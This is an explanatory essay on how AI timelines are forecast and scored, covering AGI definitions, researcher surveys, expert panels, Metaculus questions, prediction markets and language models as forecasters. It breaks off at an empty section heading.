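# Improving the evidence behind AI forecasts: what current methods can and cannot tell decisionmakers

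## What does an AI forecast claim, and how can the claim be checked?

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, or what effects it will have had by a stated date. Some forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, some from websites such as Metaculus where volunteers post probabilities, and some from small research groups that extend trends in computing power or test scores. Most are about when AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do most of the work people do. The date matters to anyone whose plans take years to carry out, such as a government that wants retraining programmes ready before jobs disappear or a company about to build a data centre.

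Forecast dates differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they answer different questions under the same name. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two causes, starting with the event being forecast.

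### Existence, use and effect

A capability exists once some system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. It is in use once widely sold products or ordinary workflows include it. Its effects begin when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects.

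A computer scientist who forecasts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who forecasts "no major labour effect until 2045" can both be right, as in an example from Sarma and colleagues. A laboratory could train a system in 2030 that does most paid work as well as people do, and employment figures might still not move substantially until 2045. The system may be expensive to run, regulators may keep it out of medicine for a while, and firms may have to reorganise before they get much out of it. A fifteen-year gap is plausible. Sarma and colleagues cite studies of American factories that put two to four decades between the first adoption of electricity and productivity gains across the sector.

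The two forecasts are compatible, but they may still be unlikely to both come true. Software spreads faster than electric motors did (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and a system that can do most work could presumably help install itself. Someone who expects fast adoption for these reasons disagrees with the economist about what will happen, so more careful definitions won't resolve the disagreement.

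Which event a forecast should predict depends on the decision it informs. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists, even if no one sells it. A forecast of economic effects is more useful to a labour ministry, but the ministry has to start building its capacity to respond before those effects appear.

### What counts as AGI

Sarma and colleagues use "AGI" for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's founding charter. The definition doesn't specify how much "most" is or which tasks count, and the choice of threshold can greatly affect a forecast. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the share of paid human tasks that AI could do. The median answers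 gave a 50% chance of AI reaching 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the forecast time.

Other definitions of AGI set different requirements. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, count only cognitive work, and by that definition they find it plausible that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is much stricter. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must also be commercially available, so a system that exists only inside a laboratory doesn't count. The forecast therefore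 partly concerns whether the system is available for use, as well as whether it exists.

The largest surveys of AI researchers avoid the term and ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which includes tasks such as plumbing and surgery. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round of the survey, in which another group of respondents answered a question about full automation of labour, the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The researchers told both groups to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. The forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation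 by 2116. One would expect the two dates to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and the researchers say they do not know why they differ.

The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition is based on AI's effect, which modellers often turn into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Usage has since drifted. The economics paper *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines the term by ability, as machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans and would fully automate labour *if implemented*, which is nearly the definition of HLMI. The same paper cites researchers who hold that today's models already are AGI, in the sense of matching people across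 a wide range of cognitive tasks. Two people can therefore agree about everything current systems can and can't do, yet disagree about whether AGI is here or decades away, because they define it differently.

A scale could replace the AGI threshold, but it would not reliably show how close a system is to AGI, because AI ability is uneven. In 2025, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten cognitive domains borrowed from human intelligence testing, and got 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

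### The forms a forecast takes

With the target fixed, a forecast can still make several kinds of claim, and they differ in what would count against them.

A date distribution spreads probability over years. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The result for HLMI was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Quoting only 2047 leaves out the 10% chance by 2027, which may be more useful for planning against an early arrival. Curves of this type always reach 100% eventually, so fitting them assumes that every respondent thinks the event will happen, as a former employee of the group behind the survey notes in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*.

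The Forecasting Research Institute handles "never" separately. It runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments), and it first asked them for a plain probability that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when, supposing that AGI does arrive, and the median answer was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". Multiplying the two answers gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the even-odds year falls somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is rough, because medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly.)

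A trend line does not include a probability that the trend will continue. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. Sarma and colleagues note that, if the trend continues, it will reach week-long projects in the late 2020s, or by early 2027 if a recent speed-up lasts. To turn this into a forecast, someone has to judge how likely the trend is to continue, using more than the trend data. To make it a forecast about AGI, they also have to explain how week-long software projects relate to AGI.

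Conditional forecasts state what will happen if some event occurs or some policy is adopted. Decisionmakers usually want this kind of forecast, because an unconditional 20% chance of a disaster does not show whether a given policy would lower that chance. Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, describes a typical problem in which a forecast shows that a risk is high if nobody acts, people then act, and the forecast can never be scored because its condition was not met.

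A scenario is a story about one possible future. *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows AI from the systems of that year to the automation of AI research. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written, so whether a single detail turns out right or wrong is only weak evidence about the general picture. Military planners use scenarios anyway, because a plan for a specific crisis can be useful even if that crisis is unlikely.

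### Writing a question that can be settled

Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened. This is harder for AI than for elections. Sempere reports that a colleague counted at least five ways to define "human-level AGI", and shows that even questions about hardware are hard to specify. A question about computing operations per dollar has to state the numerical precision and whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. It also needs a rule for deals in which a chip-maker invests in a start-up that spends the money on the chip-maker's chips.

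Tight criteria make it easier to agree on whether a forecast came true, but they make the forecast less relevant. To settle a question clearly, a forecasting platform has to pick concrete tests, which are usually easier to satisfy than the broad idea behind them. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes forecast dates on these platforms earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

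The Forecasting Research Institute instead relies on a panel's judgment, and its AGI question resolves "yes" if more than half of the panel agree that AGI exists. This avoids an endless list of tests, but the forecast is then partly about the panel's future opinions. That difference led to a dispute in 2025, when the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any software engineer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to presenting the answers as probabilities of the scenario, because the question had asked what share of the panel would pick that scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who was certain that 23% would pick it, and that the other 77% would pick something slower, would also have answered 23.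 According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the institute reworded the result.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about one in ten of the events the forecaster put at 10% should happen.

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster's score is the average over all the questions. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 25%. If the event happens, the first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.06.

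If the true chance is $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected cost is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

which is smallest when $f = p$, so a forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. The formula also shows how little one outcome settles. If the true chance in the example was 10%, the 25% forecast was the worse one, but only by about 0.02 per question on average. The single surprise gave it a lead of 0.25.

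How many questions does it take, then? Take two forecasters who both say "10%" a great deal. For one of them the events occur 10% of the time, and for the other they occur 20% of the time, which is a serious fault if the events are disasters. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of accusing the good forecaster, an 80% chance of catching the bad one), the number of questions needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} + 0.84\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8}}{0.2 - 0.1}\right)^2 \approx 85$$

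Over 85 questions, we would expect eight or nine events for the good forecaster and about seventeen for the bad one. Over twenty questions, we would expect two and four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The figure of 85 assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are. One strong new model can raise the scores on a dozen tests in the same week, and everyone who expected slow progress then gets all twelve questions wrong for the same reason. If the average correlation between outcomes is just 0.1, 85 questions provide about as much information as 9 independent ones, and adding more questions of the same kind never provides as much as 10 would.

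Rare events make forecasts harder to check. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which would take fifty years to arrive on average. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%. A good score can also mislead. Sempere mentions a set of 25-year political forecasts with a Brier score of 0.07. That would be impressive if about half the events had happened, but if only 7 or 8% had, someone who forecast that percentage for every question would have scored about as well.

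### Why nobody has a track record on AGI

AGI, on any of the demanding definitions, is a single event that hasn't happened, so a forecaster can't have a hit rate on it. When it does happen, each forecaster will have one result, while the modest test above requires about 85.

Dated forecasts can be tested a little as their early years pass. According to the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2016 round of the survey put a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2025. That year ended without machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.01 (0.10 squared, where 0 is perfect). The outcome favours a rival forecast of 1% by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which is very weak evidence.

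Another option is to score forecasters on questions that resolve sooner. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best measured figure at the time was 1.5 hours. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for one model. Questions like this give quick feedback, but a forecaster who does well on them may still forecast AGI badly. For example, expecting slow change could help on short-range questions but mislead on a long-range question about upheaval. Rewards also stop working properly near the event because, as Sempere observes, a bet that unimaginable wealth will arrive pays out when the prize is worth least.

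### The RAND report

The lack of resolved cases is central to the argument of Sarma and colleagues, whose March 2026 report gives no date of its own for AGI. They review the forecasting methods, judge their reliability and discuss the implications for strategy, mainly for the United States government. Forecasts from surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved earlier, and they regard that movement as a real signal. But they argue that the methods are immature, so decisionmakers should treat forecasts as a source of scenarios to prepare for, invest in capacities that are useful whenever AGI comes, and fund better evidence.

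The first half relies on the methods being independent of one another, but the paper notes that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce shared errors. The paper also cites an "independent European policy assessment" as agreeing with the general direction. That assessment is by Negele and colleagues, and RAND published it.

The authors are unusually open about how they worked. Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting from the lead researcher's outlines, and the team reviewed and revised the drafts over many rounds. They state that the work is not a systematic review; much of the literature it covers is blog posts, forum discussions and self-published models. They list the faults they kept finding in the drafts, including invented citations and distinct concepts treated as the same, and say that every co-author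 checked every reference.

At least two errors of the second sort seem to have survived. In one passage, RAND defines HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" and attaches the results of Grace and colleagues to that definition. The wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and sets a far lower bar than "every task better and more cheaply". Elsewhere, RAND writes that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the Grace survey's instructions were to ignore adoption. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway, but that is a guess. A planner who accepted RAND's explanation would conclude that AI researchers expect a delay of 69 years between machines that can do all the work and an economy that uses them, although the survey had no question about that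 delay.

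## What do surveys, crowds and markets measure?

Two groups of AI researchers gave forecasts 69 years apart when asked nearly the same question in different words. RAND took that gap for a delay in adoption. Most published AGI dates come from asking people in this way, and each date depends on who answered, how the question was worded, and how the answers were combined.

### Surveys of AI researchers

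AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI venues. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

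| Answers from | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts first gave the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and later as 2060.)

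The HLMI column looks like a group of people steadily moving their forecasts earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved slightly earlier, while the date for full automation, in the last column, moved about 26 years later. It is hard to think of any news about AI that should have had both effects.

Each of these years results from a fair amount of processing. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* explains that half of the respondents receive fixed years and give probabilities, while the other half receive fixed probabilities and give years. AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and can have a long right tail, to each person's answers. The published year is the one in which the average of these curves crosses 50%.

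The year in which the average curve reaches 50% may be one that no respondent believes in. If one respondent is sure of a date near 2030 and another is sure of a date near 2090, their average curve climbs to 50% around 2030 and stays there for about sixty years. A tiny change in either person's answers could then put the "50% year" almost anywhere in between. Real respondents are less certain, but AI Impacts found that they disagreed widely. The spread of the average curve therefore reflects both individuals' uncertainty and the disagreement between them. Results also depend on whether a survey asks for the probability by a fixed year or the year for a fixed probability. Sarma and colleagues estimate the effect of such framing at ten to fifteen years when the definition is held constant.

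### What the 69-year gap says about wording

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the question about tasks (HLMI) or the one about occupations (full automation), so the two groups should have held similar views about AI. The gap between their answers, 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in the next wave, must therefore come from the wording or the surrounding questions.

The two dates are also in the wrong order. Occupations are made of tasks, so full automation could become feasible before HLMI but can't become feasible after it. A single person who answered 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation would be contradicting themselves.

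One possible cause is what respondents had just been thinking about. Before asking the occupations group about all jobs, AI Impacts asked them about particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had them name a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" without a particular job in mind. The blogger Zvi stresses in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is a high bar because it covers physical as well as intellectual work, but respondents may not have taken it that literally. Or perhaps "occupation" brings to mind employers, licences and customers, even for respondents who read the instruction to ignore adoption. An experiment that varied the order of the questions could cheaply separate these explanations.

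Until someone runs it, the level of these forecasts is weak evidence, because a change of wording shifts the answer by more than most plans can accommodate. Changes in the forecasts over time are better evidence. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly all of the questions match those of 2016 and 2022. Any bias in the HLMI wording should therefore be about the same in each wave and mostly cancel out in comparisons between waves.

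However, the respondents changed between surveys. For the 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts widened its invitations from two venues to six, so the new respondents could explain some of the large drop between 2022 and 2023. A change in respondents is a less likely explanation for the move from 2047 to 2042, since AI Impacts drew on six venues both times, but the response rate had fallen by a third.

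AI Impacts' reanalysis suggests pooling the two questions and quoting a range instead of a single year, with a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range conveys the uncertainty better than quoting 2047 alone. But it still averages conflicting answers, and nobody has explained the conflict, so respondents' true views could be near either end.

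### Who doesn't answer

With a 10% response rate, the 90% who didn't respond could in principle change any result. Portfolio reports that 51% of the researchers who responded to the latest wave gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among everyone invited, the share who hold that view could be anywhere from about 5%, if no non-respondents share it, to about 95%, if all of them do. The survey data alone can't rule out either extreme, though nobody expects non-respondents to be that different.

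A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey at all, but granted that AI Impacts had taken steps against this. The effect of such a bias on the forecast dates is less obvious. The other known gap in the sample concerns AI company staff, who are probably under-represented because their companies have been publishing less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. Some leaders of these companies expect AGI within one to four years, so this gap probably makes the survey's dates too late.

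AI Impacts has a good answer to the charge that its risk figures depend on wording, but it doesn't address whether they depend on the answer format. Its *FAQ* points out that the 2023 survey asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four versions, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. All four versions asked for a percentage. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public using odds and some examples of very unlikely events instead of percentages, the median estimate of extinction risk changed by a factor of about 750,000, by one critic's calculation. The effect on AI researchers might be much smaller, since they are more used to probabilities, but the agreement among the four versions doesn't test for it.

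### A panel that answers every month

AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the answers it collected in December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to track opinion more closely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of experts, whose answers the institute compares with those of the general public. Superforecasters answer the same questions. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

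The main advantage of a panel is that it surveys the same people each time. When the median answer changes between two AI Impacts waves, respondents may have changed their minds, or different people may have replied. In a panel, a change in the median mostly means that members have changed their minds, as long as few drop out.

Many of LEAP's questions concern quantities that someone will eventually measure. For example, the median expert predicted that AI would use 7% of American electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. Experts also write down their reasons, which can be more useful than the numbers. One panellist who expected moderate progress by 2030 argued that, if METR's trend in task length held, AI would by then be doing software tasks that take people weeks or months. A reader who thinks METR's trend has little to do with AGI can see exactly where they disagree with this panellist, which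 they couldn't learn from a median.

In the June 2026 update, the median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. These dates are hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2042, even though HLMI is the harder target and they answered more than a year before the panel did. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, while the institute's AGI only has to cover non-physical work. A world with HLMI would therefore have everything the institute's definition requires, except that the system must also be on sale and the panel must agree that it counts. The difference must come from the people or the format, so it would be a mistake to read the AGI and HLMI dates as successive milestones.

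### The scenario question

The dispute over LEAP's scenario question shows how a question's format can make the answers harder to interpret. Panellists predicted how the panel's votes would divide between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. On average, they expected 23% of the votes to go to rapid progress and 28% to slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

Besides the confusion between vote shares and probabilities, critics objected that panellists only had to pick the "best match" to reality. In the slowest scenario the institute offered, AI is already a useful assistant in many jobs. Someone who expected AI to stall completely would have had to choose this "slow" scenario, as would someone who expected every detail of it to come true. A vote for a scenario therefore isn't a forecast that its details will come true.

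The institute accepted that it should have included this qualification, and the new wording in *Introducing LEAP* includes it. But at least one panellist admitted in the discussion that he had misread the question. If some panellists gave their own probability and others predicted a share of votes, the average of 23% mixes two different quantities, and rewording the report can't separate them.

### When experts and superforecasters argue

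LEAP's panellists don't have to persuade each other. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the institute tested whether argument would bring people's forecasts together. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Between June and October, they forecast the chances of various catastrophes by 2100. They worked alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written.

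Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to try now, but the prevailing opinion they are rewarded for predicting could be wrong.

Months of discussion hardly reduced the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. At the end, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts' odds were about eight times the superforecasters', so a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely to appear if AI will cause extinction by 2100 as if it won't to reach the experts' estimate. Very few arguments are that strong, and most participants had probably heard the main ones before.

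Participants may not have resolved their disagreement about AI because the tournament had dozens of questions and nobody could go deeply into all of them. The institute therefore ran a smaller follow-up in 2023, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spent eight weeks on this one disagreement. The extra effort brought the groups only slightly closer. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

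The follow-up also included a search for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. The best one that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Both groups expected roughly the same things in the next few years and disagreed about what would come later. Similarly, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected very early AGI forecast the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. When two views imply the same near-term forecasts, scoring those forecasts can't show which view is right.

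Events may have changed superforecasters' views more than argument did. In the 2022 tournament, they gave about a 21% chance that AGI would exist by 2050, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as judge. In 2026, their median date for AGI was 2047, assuming it arrives this century. If they are about as confident as the experts (80%) that it will, they now give it a bit over a 40% chance by 2050. The comparison is loose because the definitions and some of the forecasters differ. But it suggests that four years of AI progress roughly doubled the group's probability of AGI by 2050, while months of persuasion had barely changed its forecasts of extinction.

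### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and earn points for accuracy. The site has two well-known questions about AGI, and newspapers often quote their median dates without mentioning what has to happen by then.

The easier question is about the first "weakly general" AI system. One system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019;
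- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reading (Winogrande or something comparable);
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school-leavers' exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play and explore all 24 rooms.

The harder question, on the first "general" AI system, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and sound. The system must also assemble a detailed model car from written instructions when given suitable robotic hardware, average 90% on a broad exam of academic knowledge with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

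Neither list has much to do with most economically valuable work. A system could pass every item on the harder list and still be unable to run a small office for a month, while a system that could do all office work might fail because of the model car. Because the same system must meet every condition, the date depends on whichever condition is met last.

Resolving these questions also depends on someone running the tests. That is a problem for the easier question, because the Loebner Prize is no longer awarded and a company that trains on much of the internet would struggle to show that its data included fewer than ten SAT papers. Criteria like these could make platform dates later than survey dates for reasons unrelated to how capable AI is, whereas Sarma and colleagues expect concrete criteria to make them earlier.

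Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus dates for the first "general" AI system went from about fifty years away to about five years away by 2025, even for the harder question, which includes robotics. The dates have since stopped moving earlier. At the end of 2024, the median for the harder question was 2031. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions had it at October 2032, with about 1,900 forecasters, and had the easier question at August 2028, with about 1,800. The harder question's date therefore moved more than a year later during eighteen months of fast progress in AI. RAND's finding that forecasts have moved earlier across methods is right over five years, but it doesn't describe those eighteen months on Metaculus.

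Such movements are hard to interpret. Metaculus calculates a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so the figure depends more on the people who forecast lately. It can shift when a famous model launch attracts different forecasters. Metaculus doesn't choose its forecasters to represent any profession, and people who volunteer to forecast AGI are presumably more interested in it than most.

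### Why distant questions reward accuracy poorly

Metaculus does not score forecasters on its AGI questions until those questions resolve. Forecasters who want points or a reputation do better to spend their time on many questions that close soon. The careful updating that makes crowds accurate on elections is therefore likely to be weaker on AGI questions.

Prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, should in theory do better because a wrong price is an opportunity to make money. Over long periods this stops working. Imagine a share that pays $1 if AGI exists by 2040, fourteen years from now, and suppose that everyone agrees the true chance is 60%. The money could instead earn 4% a year in a safe account, where it would grow by a factor of $1.04^{14} \approx 1.73$. A trader will therefore pay at most

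$$\frac{0.60}{1.73} \approx 0.35$$

for a share that pays if AGI comes, and at most

$$\frac{0.40}{1.73} \approx 0.23$$

for the opposite share. The two shares together always pay $1, so a price of 77 cents for "yes" is the same as 23 cents for "no". At any "yes" price between 35 and 77 cents, nobody gains by trading. The market could show 40% or 75% for years, and traders who all knew that the answer was 60% would leave it alone.

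For a share that pays out in one year, the same calculation gives a range of 58 to 62 cents, so market prices on next year's questions can be informative. Some exchanges narrow the range on distant questions by paying interest on the money that traders have tied up. The interest compensates traders for waiting, but not for the risk that the exchange won't exist in 2040 or that its staff won't judge "AGI" the way they expect.

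### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions at little cost, including questions about the distant future that people find boring, so they might supply some of the effort that people won't. But the usual way of checking whether their answers are any good is unreliable. Researchers often ask a model about events that have already happened but are supposedly too recent to be in its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how the answers leak into such tests. Search engines return pages with the wrong date, and models sometimes have information about events after the official end of their training data. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a researcher includes only questions that have been settled, a model asked whether some event will happen before 2040 can infer that it already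 has. At least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used set had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids the problem by using questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset questions" about regularly updated statistics such as interest rates, share prices and temperatures, and half from "market questions" taken from four public forecasting platforms. Forecast horizons range from a week to ten years.

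In March 2026, the institute began to publish results as a Brier Index, where 50% is what a forecaster gets for always answering 50% and 100% is perfect. The published figures fit the formula

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)$$

which has a handy interpretation. An index of 80 is what a forecaster would get by putting 80% on the correct answer every time.

In April 2026, superforecasters led ForecastBench's overall table. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that they had an index score of 80.3 on market questions, compared with 75.8 for the best AI system. Good Judgment describes the AI's error as about 50% larger, which is correct for the Brier scores (0.059 against 0.039). On the index, the same gap is like the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 80% and 76%. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters,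 so it has a commercial interest in using the larger-sounding number.

Its criticism of the headlines is fair, however. In March, four models from Google DeepMind ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary table, and some commentators said AI had caught up. The institute uses that table for new entrants and scores them only on dataset questions. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen back below the superforecasters.

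The human baseline is also weak. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024, under time pressure and without teamwork. Better conditions would presumably raise their score. The models now answer different questions, and the institute adjusts statistically for difficulty. Metaculus has made a more direct comparison by giving the same questions to teams of its best forecasters and teams of the best bots. The people scored higher in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although the margin in one quarter was small enough to be chance.

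AI forecasters are nevertheless improving. In October 2025, the best model trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 on the Brier score, and models were gaining about 0.016 a year. Linear extrapolation suggests that models will match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

### Would a good AI forecaster know when AGI is coming?

Even if models matched human forecasters on ForecastBench, that would not show whether they can forecast AGI well. The questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons and the best data, where a model can look up how often something has happened before, and AGI has no such history. ForecastBench also has only yes/no questions, while a useful AGI forecast spreads probability over many years. Forecasting also requires questions that can be settled, and current models write these badly. In trials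 at Good Judgment, they relied on data that didn't exist and wrote ambiguous criteria.

Ranking forecasters by score can also reward overconfidence. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of questions that all depend on an election with two equally likely outcomes. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. One who bets everything on a single candidate gets either 0 or 1, an average of 0.5, which is much worse because lower scores are better. But half the time, the second forecaster ranks first. The answers to questions about AI progress also tend to be correlated, so a model that ranks first on them may have made one bold guess about the speed of progress and been lucky.

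Copying is the most serious problem with using a language model for a second opinion on AGI. In a ForecastBench test, GPT-4.5 received the market's forecasts along with the questions. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying is a sensible way to get a good score, because markets are fairly accurate on short-term questions. For AGI, a model can copy the surveys and Metaculus medians described above, which appear widely in the training data of any recent model. A model that answers "the early 2030s" may therefore be repeating Metaculus rather than reasoning independently. People also increasingly use AI systems to help them forecast, so their forecasts may copy the models' answers. Agreement between people and models would then be weak evidence that either is right.

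## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

A language model that copies human forecasts about AI can hardly be more accurate than those forecasts. People have scored several sets of human forecasts, mostly on questions that settled within about three years. Forecasters have broadly underestimated AI's test scores, though these errors are less independent of one another than they look. The usual summary, that forecasters underestimate AI, is much less true of AI's effects on the world.

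### The record before 2020

For decades, people predicted human-level AI informally, with vague targets and without tracking whether their predictions came true. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 such predictions, which found that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". This finding removes the usual reason for trusting an expert's date over anyone else's, although a forecast that resembles the failed ones could still be correct.

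All the failed predictions of human-level AI were too early, because nobody can show that a prediction is too late until human-level AI exists. We already know that a prediction of 1990 was wrong, for example, but we can't yet know whether 2090 is too late. So we can't tell from the record on AGI whether forecasters generally expect it too soon or too late.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reported a 2016 survey of AI researchers, acknowledged that political experts had forecast less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation, but argued that progress in fields such as computer hardware had been regular enough to forecast. The respondents expected AI to reach many narrower milestones within ten years, so checking those predictions could show which experts were reliable.

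In an early attempt to score shorter-range forecasts, Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that collects statistics on AI, held a 100-question tournament from December 2018 to December 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports 2,700 predictions and an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had settled. A forecaster who put 62% on the correct answer every time would get about the same score. But if only about 18% of the events happened, answering 18% to every question would have done as well. Many questions were also still open, and those that settled early may have been easier.

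### Language models beat the forecasts

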